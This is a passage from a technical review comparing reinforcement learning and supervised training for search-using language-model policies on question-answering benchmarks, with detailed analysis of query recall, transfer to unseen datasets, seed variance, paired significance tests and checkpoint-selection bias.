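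This explains why the policies didn't stop, but not why some searched more. The increase may be due to chance, since a few lucky rollouts that happen to include a useless search can strengthen the habit. Xu and colleagues suggest that PPO's reward-predicting network can be too inaccurate to penalise redundant searches. An extra turn may also help a little by giving the model more room to reason before it answers. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

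The experiments show that a policy can come to search more without its searches becoming more useful, so a rising search count during training is not by itself a sign that the policy is learning to reason with search. They don't show that the policies are unable to detect whether a search is useful. Wasted searches carry no penalty, so even a policy that could detect that its retriever was empty would have no reason to stop searching.

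The written reasoning isn't a reliable sign either. When Xu and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before every action, the 7-billion-parameter model's average EM rose from 40.3% to 42.2%, although EM fell by up to three points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. With the instruction in place, some policies began to produce strings of empty or repetitive reasoning markers while still answering correctly. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning makes sense, so it can't discourage this until the answers get worse.

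### Does training produce better queries?

To test the queries themselves, Zhao and colleagues ran four trained Qwen3-8B policies on 2,000 questions held out from training. At each search step, they gave the untrained model the question and everything the policy had found so far, asked it to write the next query, and compared what the two queries retrieved. Recall is the percentage of the annotated supporting documents that a query finds, and overlap is the percentage of its results that had already come up in earlier steps.

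| Training method | Recall, trained | Recall, untrained | Overlap, trained | Overlap, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 37.2 | 41.7 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| GiGPO | 49.6 | 40.0 | 10.5 | 7.6 |
| IGPO | 43.1 | 43.6 | 40.2 | 36.0 |
| Tree-GRPO | 39.8 | 42.6 | 26.5 | 8.7 |

For three of the four methods, the trained policy's queries had lower recall than the untrained model's. Search-R1, which rewards only the answer, lost 4.5 points, though its queries also repeated fewer earlier results. GiGPO gained almost ten points. Reinforcement learning with a search tool can therefore improve query writing, but it doesn't always do so.

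The comparison favours the untrained model in one respect, because from the second step on that model works from a search history the trained policy produced and is explicitly asked for another query. On its own, it might have searched for the wrong thing first or not searched again. The test measures how well each model writes the next query, but not whether the untrained model could have reached that point. The 2,000 questions also come from the same three datasets as the training questions, so the improvement with GiGPO may not transfer to other datasets.

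A policy that writes better queries may still search too little. GiGPO made the fewest searches of the four methods, 1.67 per question. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its discounting, which gives more credit to steps near the end of a rollout and so favours short rollouts. *MetaRAG* (2026) used an outside language model to judge whether GiGPO policies had enough evidence when they answered, and reports that they answered too early in 35.6% of cases. *MetaRAG*'s method, which trains the policy to act on its estimate of whether it can answer yet, lowered the rate only to 30.1%.

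A series of searches can improve even when the individual queries don't, if the policy searches for the second fact more often. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues helps test this because the same untrained model writes all the answers and only the documents differ. The table shows the answers' lenient accuracy in per cent. IRCoT uses an untrained 7-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the documents | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
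|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search with the question itself | 62.1 | 74.5 | 54.5 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 13.0 |
| IRCoT, untrained | 63.2 | 75.6 | 54.5 | 50.9 | 48.7 | 16.4 |
| Search-R1, 3B | 56.6 | 68.6 | 49.4 | 41.5 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 61.3 | 73.7 | 51.9 | 58.6 | 50.8 | 27.6 |

The larger policy retrieved much better documents than IRCoT on MuSiQue, which Search-R1 had not trained on. This is good evidence that training improved the search itself and that the improvement transferred, since neither answer format nor finishing can explain better documents. But the policy's advantage over IRCoT was only two points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and it did slightly worse than IRCoT on all three single-hop benchmarks. IRCoT also uses a different search loop, so some of the difference may come from the loop or the number of documents it collects rather than from training.

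Even after training, the smaller policy retrieved worse documents on all six benchmarks than a single search with the original question did.

Training on answers alone also leaves some basic faults. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; not the StepSearch group) examined a 3-billion-parameter policy trained this way. In 23.4% of its rollouts, the policy failed to search, repeated an identical query or made an invalid search call. The retrieved text contained the answer in 43.2% of these rollouts and in 64.5% of the others. The faulty rollouts may have involved harder questions, which could explain part of the difference.

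Wang and colleagues then trained the same model in two stages. The first rewarded it only for retrieving text that contained the answer, and the second only for answering correctly. During the second stage, EM rose from 29.2% to 40.3%, while the share of rollouts that retrieved the answer rose only from 62.6% to 64.5%. Most of that 11-point gain must have come from using the retrieved text better or from giving answers in the right form. When they extended the first stage instead, retrieval kept improving but EM fell sharply. Searching and answering can evidently improve separately, and we can't tell from a higher EM alone which has changed.

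Huang and colleagues' reward for finding new evidence seems mainly to have improved the searching, and they also varied where that reward went. Average F1 over the seven benchmarks was 51.3% with the answer reward alone, 52.6% when the evidence reward went to the whole rollout and 54.3% when it went to the search that had found the evidence. All three policies trained on the same questions, so the policy trained on answers alone had not learned to search as well as it could have from those questions.

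## Is reinforcement learning the cause of the transfer?

Comparing a policy with its untrained baseline measures the effect of the whole training pipeline, including the practice questions and the feedback on answers. Reinforcement learning is only one way of using that feedback to change the model. Jayadas and colleagues ran no supervised control for their MuSiQue-trained policies, so they credit the gain to the pipeline and not to reinforcement learning specifically.

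A supervised control uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts token by token. Three supervised methods, and one version of reinforcement learning, help to narrow down the cause:

- Fine-tuning on answers trains the model to give the reference answer directly, without searching. It shows how much the questions and answers teach by themselves.
- Rejection sampling has the model attempt each question with the search tool, keeps the successful rollouts and fine-tunes the model on them. The model practises searching, but only by copying its own successes.
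- Imitation fine-tunes the model on rollouts from another model, usually a stronger one.
- Reinforcement learning without search rewards correct answers as usual but takes away the search tool.

### Rejection sampling against reinforcement learning

Jin and colleagues ran all of these except imitation, using the same Natural Questions and HotpotQA training questions they used for Search-R1. The table gives EM in per cent for 7-billion-parameter models on the five benchmarks that none of the models were trained on.

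| Training | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | TriviaQA | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, answering from memory | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 40.8 | 14.0 | 19.0 |
| None, one search | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 29.6 |
| None, repeated searches | 17.6 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 44.3 | 13.1 | 22.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 25.9 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 35.4 | 12.1 | 18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.2 | 7.2 | 29.3 | 53.7 | 19.9 | 27.9 |
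| Rejection sampling | 29.6 | 12.3 | 35.5 | 59.2 | 38.0 | 34.9 |
| Search-R1, GRPO, base model | 29.7 | 12.5 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| Search-R1, GRPO, instruction-tuned | 34.6 | 16.2 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 42.7 | 39.2 |
| Search-R1, PPO, base model | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 42.1 |
| Search-R1, PPO, instruction-tuned | 41.4 | 14.6 | 36.8 | 61.0 | 39.7 | 38.7 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, rejection sampling scored almost exactly the same as the policy trained with GRPO from the base model. It also matched that policy on Bamboogle and PopQA, and beat it by three points on TriviaQA. The other three Search-R1 policies beat rejection sampling on all five benchmarks.

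The instruction-tuned policies are the fairer comparison, because an instruction-tuned model also produced the rollouts for rejection sampling. They led rejection sampling by about four points on average. Rejection sampling achieved 34–55% of their gain over the better of the two untrained search methods on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 63–74% on MuSiQue. A good part of the transfer therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning. The lead was larger at 3 billion parameters, where the policies averaged 32% and rejection sampling averaged 26%.

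These figures depend heavily on how well each reinforcement learning run went. Jin and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter base model with one rollout per question instead of five, which turns GRPO into REINFORCE. Its score rose from 29.7% to 41.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 12.5% to 16.3% on MuSiQue. They report that GRPO's reward tended to collapse in long runs, so the low scores with five rollouts may reflect instability more than a limit of the method. Changing the number of rollouts evidently made as much difference as replacing rejection sampling with reinforcement learning.

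Fine-tuning on answers did the worst. It raised the score on Natural Questions, which was in the training data, from 13.4% to 31.8%, but lowered the scores on TriviaQA and PopQA. Reinforcement learning without search used the same questions and raised the scores on all five unseen benchmarks. However, it also let the model reason before answering, so the training method is not the only difference between the two.

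### What rejection sampling leaves out

Rejection sampling is closer to reinforcement learning than it sounds. Let r be the exact-match reward for a rollout y. If the policy π answers a question correctly with probability p, the simplest policy gradient for that question is

E[r ∇log π(y)] = p · E[∇log π(y) | y is correct].

The expectation on the right is the direction in which fine-tuning on the policy's correct rollouts would move the policy. For a single question, the two methods' first updates therefore point in the same direction.

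After that, the two methods differ. Jin and colleagues collected the rollouts for rejection sampling once, from the starting model. Reinforcement learning keeps collecting new ones from the improved policy, so it can reinforce searches that the starting model almost never made. GRPO also learns from failures and weights questions differently. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly once in five attempts and an easy one four times in five. GRPO gives the one correct rollout for the hard question an advantage of +2 and each correct rollout for the easy one +0.5, so the successes on each question have a total weight of 2. Rejection sampling, if it keeps every success, takes one example from the hard question and four from the easy one. It also takes five examples from any question the model always gets right, while GRPO learns nothing from such questions.

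More practice doesn't seem to explain the advantage of reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling used five rollouts for each of about 170,000 questions, or about 850,000 in total, while PPO used about 256,000 (500 steps with a batch size of 512). Fresh rollouts and the use of failures are more plausible explanations. Repeating rejection sampling several times, each time with the improved model, would help separate the two.

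### Copying another model's searches

Song and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation. For imitation, they fine-tuned two models for three passes on 4,768 good rollouts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. For reinforcement learning, the same two models attempted each of the 8,148 R1-Searcher training questions 16 times. The table shows EM in per cent.

| Model and training | HotpotQA (trained on) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (trained on) | Bamboogle |
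|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 37.0 | 42.5 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 58.0 | 55.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 36.0 | 38.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 55.0 | 44.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises better. It scored higher in every comparison. With the Qwen model, its lead was 21 and 13 points on the two training datasets but only five points, or six questions, on Bamboogle, the one unseen benchmark. If better generalisation were the main advantage of reinforcement learning, its lead should have shrunk less on Bamboogle.

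They also report that the imitation policies relied too much on memory. Asked when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died, one searched for George III's date of death without first looking up who the king was, and gave the wrong answer. The policy trained by reinforcement learning first searched for the king's name, found William IV and answered correctly. But the first stage of its training had rewarded it simply for searching, and 500 of the 4,768 imitation examples contained no search at all. Either of these choices could explain the difference in behaviour.

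Supervised training did much better in *Thinker* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025), which used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to build 71,000 examples from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In each example, the model splits the question into sub-questions and searches for the answer to each, unless it is confident that it already knows. Smaller models learned to reproduce these examples without reinforcement learning.

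The 7-billion-parameter version scored 46.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 22.1% on MuSiQue and 48.0% on Bamboogle, higher on each than any Search-R1 policy in the table above. On MuSiQue it scored about the same as the ReSearch policy, which was trained on that dataset. Reinforcement learning is therefore not necessary for this kind of transfer.

It's less clear how much Thinker's performance depends on its training examples. When trained on only 1% of them, a few hundred, the model averaged 40.6% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 45.2% when trained on the full set. Either the model needs very little training or the fixed procedure of splitting the question accounts for much of its score. Testing an untrained model with the same procedure would help distinguish these explanations.

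Xu, Du and colleagues then continued training the 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, and the average rose to 47.9%. The gains were mostly on the datasets used for this training, with scores on Natural Questions and HotpotQA rising by more than seven points. On the unseen multi-hop benchmarks, MuSiQue rose by only 0.9 points, while 2WikiMultiHopQA fell by 0.6 and Bamboogle by 2.4.

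### Thinker against SD-Search

A newer reinforcement learning method, *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), matches Thinker without needing a larger model. *SD-Search* adds a second training signal to GRPO. After the policy has attempted a question five times, the same model receives a list of the queries from all five attempts and which attempts succeeded. With this list, the model assigns different probabilities to the words of each query, and training moves the ordinary policy, which does not see the list, towards those probabilities.

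At 3 billion parameters, SD-Search trained from the base model averaged 0.428 EM and Thinker averaged 0.430, a difference well within the variation between seeds. At 7 billion, SD-Search averaged 0.471 from the base model and 0.476 from the instruction-tuned one, while Thinker averaged 0.452. But these averages include Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which both methods trained on. The next table separates these two datasets from the rest, using instruction-tuned models throughout and giving EM in per cent.

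| Size and method | Two training datasets | Five unseen benchmarks | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Thinker | 42.0 | 43.5 | 46.9 | 21.4 | 43.0 |
| 3B, SD-Search | 44.7 | 41.9 | 41.9 | 18.4 | 42.7 |
| 7B, Thinker | 43.6 | 45.9 | 46.9 | 22.1 | 45.2 |
| 7B, SD-Search | 48.3 | 47.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 | 47.6 |

SD-Search did better on the training datasets at both model sizes. On the unseen benchmarks, Thinker led at 3 billion parameters and SD-Search led by 1.5 points at 7 billion. Most of that lead comes from eight Bamboogle questions, and without Bamboogle it shrinks to 0.2 points. The comparison gives little reason to think that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation.

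Model size seems to matter. Ma and colleagues also compared Thinker with AutoRefine, which uses reinforcement learning without hindsight. Thinker's average was 3.7 points higher at 1.5 billion parameters but 0.3 points lower at 7 billion and 0.5 lower at 14 billion. They suggest that a larger student gains less from a fixed teacher. Small models also produce fewer successful rollouts for reinforcement learning to use, which would give the same pattern. At 7 billion parameters, however, Thinker still averaged higher on the five unseen benchmarks, with 45.9% against AutoRefine's 45.0%.

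### Does supervised training only memorise?

The belief that reinforcement learning should transfer better owes much to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the visual setting. Models trained by reinforcement learning handled the changes, while the supervised models kept applying the rules they had learned. However, the reinforcement learning started from a model that already had supervised training, which the paper describes as necessary to stabilise the output format.

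Later work suggests why the claim might be true. According to several studies reviewed in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), reinforcement learning tends to change a model less and cause less forgetting because it trains the model on its own outputs. But that paper also reports that ordinary supervised training can match or beat reinforcement learning with suitable data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning has an advantage for models that handle images and text, but tries to close the gap by filtering the supervised data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that some of the studies behind the claim used no long reasoning examples or trained only briefly.

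The strongest evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning causes the transfer comes from Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct solution per problem did as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks, which is consistent with the slogan quoted in the paper's title.

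Reinforcement learning used eight rollouts per problem. When Hou and colleagues gave supervised training the same number of correct rollouts as reinforcement learning, about 39,000, it performed almost as well. When they matched the total by adding about 98,000 incorrect rollouts, it performed equally well. They suggest that the incorrect rollouts still contain useful intermediate steps. Supervised training on a mixture of rollouts from two models then outperformed reinforcement learning.

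Nine tenths of that mixture came from the model they had trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that supervised training can pass on behaviour that generalises, but reinforcement learning may still have been needed to produce it.

Answer formatting probably explains some of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7% and one of the supervised models scored 1.1%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the supervised model must usually have failed to answer in a form the scoring program could read. That test alone accounts for (45.7 − 1.1)/12 = 3.7 points of the difference between their averages.

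### Which comparisons are well matched?

| Comparison | Questions | Search tool and procedure | Amount of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues: rejection sampling and Search-R1 | Same | Same | About 850,000 attempts from the starting model; about 256,000 rollouts with PPO |
| Song and colleagues: imitation and reinforcement learning | Same two datasets, different selections | Same search format | 4,768 examples; about 130,000 rollouts |
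| Ma and colleagues: Thinker and SD-Search | Same two datasets | Same corpus and retriever, different prompts and procedures | 71,000 examples from a larger model; the policy's own rollouts |
| Hou and colleagues: supervised training and reinforcement learning | Same | No search | Same number of rollouts |

Only Hou and colleagues matched the number of rollouts, and their models didn't search. The rejection-sampling comparison is the best controlled of the search experiments, so its four-point lead for the instruction-tuned policies is the most useful estimate of what reinforcement learning adds on unseen benchmarks. Those policies were trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the lead could differ after training on MuSiQue alone.

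## How much could the scores change with other questions, seeds or checkpoints?

A published score usually comes from one set of test questions, one training run and one saved checkpoint. Other choices would have given different scores, so a gain is evidence of transfer only if it is larger than the differences these choices alone produce.

### What can 125 questions show?

Suppose a policy would answer a share p of questions correctly if it faced an unlimited supply of similar ones. On a random sample of n questions, its score varies around p with a standard error of

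SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and about 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of p. The ReSearch policy trained from the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 43.2% on Bamboogle's 125 questions. The standard error is √(0.432 × 0.568 / 125) = 0.044, so the 95% interval is 43.2% ± 8.7 points, or roughly 35% to 52%.

The policy trained from the instruction-tuned model scored 42.4%, which is 53 correct answers instead of 54. Chen and colleagues write that starting from an instruction-tuned model gives better results on every benchmark and at both model sizes, but their table shows this exception and a tie on MuSiQue at 32 billion parameters. The one-question difference is too small to show which starting model is better.

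The best untrained baseline answered 31 questions correctly, or 24.8%, which is 18.4 points below the base-model policy. The variances of two independent scores add, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.044² + 0.039²) = 0.059, or 5.9 points. The policy's lead is about three times that, and chance in the selection of questions would rarely produce so large a gap.

The next table applies the same formula to the instruction-tuned policy's scores. It gives the distance from each score to either end of its 95% interval, in points, for the full test sets and for smaller samples.

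| Benchmark | EM | Full test set | Sample of 500 | Sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 47.6% | ±0.9 (12,576 questions) | ±4.4 | ±6.9 |
| HotpotQA | 43.5% | ±1.1 (7,405 questions) | ±4.3 | ±6.9 |
| MuSiQue | 22.3% | ±1.7 (2,417 questions) | ±3.6 | ±5.8 |
| Bamboogle | 42.4% | ±8.7 (125 questions) | – | – |

Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. Testing on a sample saves a lot of computing, but it can make a method's advantage impossible to confirm. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 725 test questions, 200 from each of the three larger benchmarks and the rest from Bamboogle. Its method adds a reward for search behaviour that a language model judges to be good. The method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.5 to 2.0 points in average EM, depending on model size. At 8 billion parameters, the standard error is up to 1.8 points for each average and up to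 2.5 for the difference. The method's lead at all three model sizes is encouraging, but all three comparisons used the same questions, so a sample that happened to suit the method could have helped it every time.

Liu and colleagues averaged their scores over five evaluation runs. This addresses a different source of chance, because a model that samples its words at random can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models 20 times each and found that scores on a mathematics test of only 30 questions varied by up to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Jayadas and colleagues avoid the problem by always taking the most probable next token. Neither approach makes a set of 125 questions more representative of those another person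 might have written.

### Bamboogle's weight in the average

Seven benchmarks with 51,713 questions between them ought to give a very precise average. But an unweighted average of the seven has a standard error of

√(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE₇²) / 7,

and Bamboogle's standard error is far larger than the others. For the best run of Jayadas and colleagues, the one that averaged 0.352, the formula gives 0.0066, or 0.7 points. Bamboogle alone contributes 90% of the variance. Leaving it out would cut the 95% interval from about ±1.3 points to ±0.5.

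Answering one more Bamboogle question correctly raises the seven-benchmark average by 0.11 points, as much as answering 114 more PopQA questions correctly. If two policies differ by less than two points on this average, a different set of Bamboogle questions might well reverse their order. It would be sensible to report the average with and without Bamboogle.

### Comparing two systems on the same questions

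These calculations treat the two scores as independent, although both systems answer the same questions. A paired test uses this. It ignores the questions that both systems get right or both get wrong, because those can't affect the difference. Suppose the first system alone is right on b questions and the second alone on c. The difference between their scores is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about

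√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed disagreements.

On Bamboogle, the 7-billion-parameter Thinker model answered 60 questions correctly and SD-Search answered 68. Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on how many questions only one of them answered correctly.

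| Questions on which they disagreed | SD-Search right / Thinker right | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 / 0 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 10 / 2 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 14 / 6 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 24 / 16 | 0.27 |

The lead would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the two policies disagreed on at most 12 of the 125 questions. So few disagreements are unlikely between policies trained by such different methods.

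ReSearch's lead over its baseline passes the test even in the least favourable case, where the two systems have no correct answers in common. They would then disagree on 85 questions, with ReSearch right on 54 and the baseline on 31. If the systems were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.02. Any correct answers they share would lower that probability.

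Most of these studies publish only total scores, so readers can't run the paired test. Releasing a file that marks each answer right or wrong would take almost no effort.

### How much do training runs differ?

Training also involves chance. The seed determines the order of the questions and which rollouts the policy produces, and early differences can affect everything the policy learns afterwards. Ma and colleagues trained three methods at 3 billion parameters with five seeds each. The table shows, in points, their results for SD-Search and the standard error from the formula above, which they don't report.

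| Benchmark | Mean EM | Standard deviation over five seeds | Standard error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 47.0% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| TriviaQA | 62.4% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| PopQA | 46.7% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| HotpotQA | 42.5% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42.0% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| MuSiQue | 18.8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Bamboogle | 40.2% | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Average of seven | 42.8% | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The other two methods varied about as much, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 2.8 points on Bamboogle and 0.7 and 0.8 on the average. On the larger benchmarks, the seed matters more than the choice of questions. A study that tests one run on all 12,576 questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA can therefore report a very narrow interval even though another run of the same method could score two or three points higher or lower.

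Five seeds are enough to confirm one of the paper's main comparisons. SD-Search averaged 42.8% and AutoRefine 40.4%, a lead of 2.4 points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.8²/5 + 0.8²/5) = 0.5 points, so the lead is nearly five standard errors.

The average scores of SD-Search (42.8%) and Thinker (42.9%) are indistinguishable, but the two methods differ on individual benchmarks. Thinker leads by 4.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.3 on MuSiQue, while SD-Search leads by 2.9 on Natural Questions and 3.0 on TriviaQA. All four differences are more than three standard errors. At this model size, Thinker, which was trained by imitation, transfers better to unseen multi-hop questions.

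Seeds can matter much more than this. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a study of Greek-language reasoning, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned the same model three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Their models learned from examples and had no search tool, so the size of the spread may not carry over to search policies, but the pattern of two close scores and one much lower one might. If a study runs each method only once, readers can't tell whether a low score comes from a worse method or a bad run.

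### Why the two kinds of error don't simply add

All five SD-Search policies answered the same 125 Bamboogle questions, so the spread between seeds doesn't measure how much the score depends on the choice of questions. If those questions happen to suit SD-Search, all five scores are too high, even if they are close together.

It would also be wrong to add the seed variance to the variance from the formula, because they partly measure the same thing. Suppose that question i has a probability pᵢ of being answered correctly, taken over all the seeds one could train with, and that seeds affect each question independently. Then

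p(1 − p)/n = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n + variance of pᵢ/n.

The first term on the right is the variation due to the seed, and it is the only term that contributes to differences between seeds tested on the same questions. The second is the variation due to some questions being easier than others. The formula for a single run already includes both.

On Bamboogle, the total error is 4.4 points. Seeds account for 2.6, which leaves √(4.4² − 2.6²) = 3.5 points for the questions. Adding the seed error to the total would count it twice and give 5.1. Averaging five seeds reduces the total error to √(3.5² + 2.6²/5) = 3.7 points. More seeds can't reduce it below 3.5, because they don't affect the error from the questions.

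The assumption of independence clearly fails on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where scores vary by 1.5 points across seeds but the formula gives a total of only 0.4. Some seeds must produce policies that are better or worse on many questions at once, which the formula can't account for. The seed variance has to be added separately for this dataset, and it makes up nearly all the uncertainty.

A researcher who knows which questions were answered correctly with each seed doesn't have to choose between these cases. They can repeatedly resample both the seeds and the questions, recalculate the difference each time, and see how much it varies.

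### What can three seeds show?

The next table breaks down the results of Jayadas and colleagues by reward and seed (42 to 44). It gives the average EM on the seven benchmarks at the best checkpoint within each step limit. Seed 42 had a limit of 180 steps, so it has only one column.

| Reward | Seed 42, up to step 180 | Seed 43, up to step 180 | Seed 44, up to step 180 | Seed 43, up to step 230 | Seed 44, up to step 312 |
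|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.313 | 0.309 |
| F1 alone | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.291 | 0.352 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.264 | 0.318 |

Up to step 180, the exact-match reward came last with all three seeds. Jayadas and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether this could be chance. If the reward made no difference, the three reward labels would be interchangeable within each seed, and exact match would have a one-in-three chance of coming last. The chance of it coming last with all three seeds would be (1/3)³ = 1/27, or about 0.037.

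That figure assumes that they had predicted in advance that exact match would do worst. They had planned to test this reward but hadn't recorded a prediction, and in their pilot with a smaller model, F1 with the floor had looked weakest. The probability rises to 2/27 (0.074) if exact match coming first every time would have been just as noteworthy, or to 3/27 (0.111) if any of the three rewards coming last every time would have been. They report all three figures. Without a recorded prediction, the second or third is fairer, and neither is significant at the 5% level.

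The test uses only the order of the scores, so with three seeds it can never give a probability below 1/27, however large the differences. A paired t-test uses the size of the differences and is even less favourable. F1 alone beat exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points on the three seeds, an average of 3.3 with a standard error of 1.8, which gives a probability of about 0.20. The result is suggestive, but it needs more seeds.

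The gain over the untrained model is large enough to report without the same caution. Up to step 180, the policies trained with F1 alone averaged 0.305, against 0.092 before training. Their standard deviation was 0.019, so the standard error of the mean is 0.019/√3 = 0.011. The gain of 0.213 is about 19 times that.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos note about their own runs. The same calculation here gives a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.12 for the standard deviation. Even at 0.12, the gain would be about three standard errors.

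### How many seeds does a comparison need?

To detect a true difference Δ between two methods whose runs vary with standard deviation σ, each method needs about

n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ²/Δ²

seeds. For a test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z_β is 0.84. With σ = 0.019 and a difference of two points, this gives

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.019/0.02)² ≈ 14.2,

or 15 seeds for each method. For a 90% chance it would be 19. The next table gives the number for an 80% chance with three values of σ: SD-Search's spread on the seven-benchmark average, the spread of the policies that Jayadas and colleagues trained with F1 alone, and SD-Search's spread on Bamboogle.

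| True difference | σ = 0.008 | σ = 0.019 | σ = 0.026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11 | 57 | 107 |
| 2 points | 3 | 15 | 27 |
| 5 points | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest seed counts are too low, because the formula treats σ as known and one run of each method gives no estimate of it. In practice, even a very large gain needs at least two or three seeds to detect. Errors in σ also change the count greatly. Detecting a two-point difference could take 4 seeds if the true σ is 0.010, or more than 500 if it is 0.12.

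Using the same seeds for each method can reduce the number needed. Scores for the two F1 rewards rose and fell together across seeds because each seed gave both the same order of questions, and the difference between them varied by only 1.1 points. Scores for F1 alone and exact match moved together much less, so sharing seeds hardly helped that comparison.

Whether more than one training seed is needed depends on the claim. Testing a released ReSearch model on enough questions can show whether that model is better than its baseline. The claim that training on MuSiQue produces policies that transfer is about the training method, so testing it also requires further training runs, which could contradict it.

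### Choosing the best checkpoint

Each score in the table of nine runs comes from the best of 18 to 31 checkpoints, chosen on the test questions, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If all the checkpoints in a run were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would be too high by an average of 1.8 points with 18 checkpoints and 2.1 points with 31.

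The inflation is probably smaller in practice, because real checkpoints differ in quality and neighbouring ones resemble each other. Some of the best checkpoint's advantage is also real and useful, and only the part that depends on these particular test questions would disappear with new ones. Still, of F1's three leads over exact match, Jayadas and colleagues consider only the 6.9-point lead at seed 44 clearly larger than this effect.

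Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives an example of this inflation. Verma chose checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter search policy using about 36 questions per dataset. The best one scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. With 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and nearby checkpoints changed places in the ranking. Verma attributes this to the noise of a small test, which has a 95% interval of about ±16 points with 36 questions. Noise alone could have moved the scores either way, but both fell, as one would expect after choosing a checkpoint for its high scores.

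Verma now chooses checkpoints on 500 questions, which gives each score an interval of ±4.4 points. The difference between two independent scores has a wider interval, ±6.2 points, so Verma is too optimistic in expecting to detect a five-point difference. A paired test could be more sensitive. Two evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per dataset, also gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. Verma hasn't found the cause but lists the answer-scoring code, the tool description and the state of the retriever among the possible causes.

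Choosing a checkpoint on the test questions also makes an out-of-domain benchmark a little less out-of-domain, because the study has used the benchmark's questions to select the policy it reports. A study can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on other questions or fixing the number of training steps in advance. During ReSearch training, Chen and colleagues checked progress every ten steps on 100 questions from MuSiQue's development set. Using those questions to choose a checkpoint would keep HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle out of the selection.

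Reporting the best checkpoint can also hide a failure. With F1 alone and seed 43, the test score collapsed between steps 130 and 190 before recovering. The table shows 0.283 for that run, but not that stopping at step 150 would have produced a much worse policy.

### Runs of different lengths

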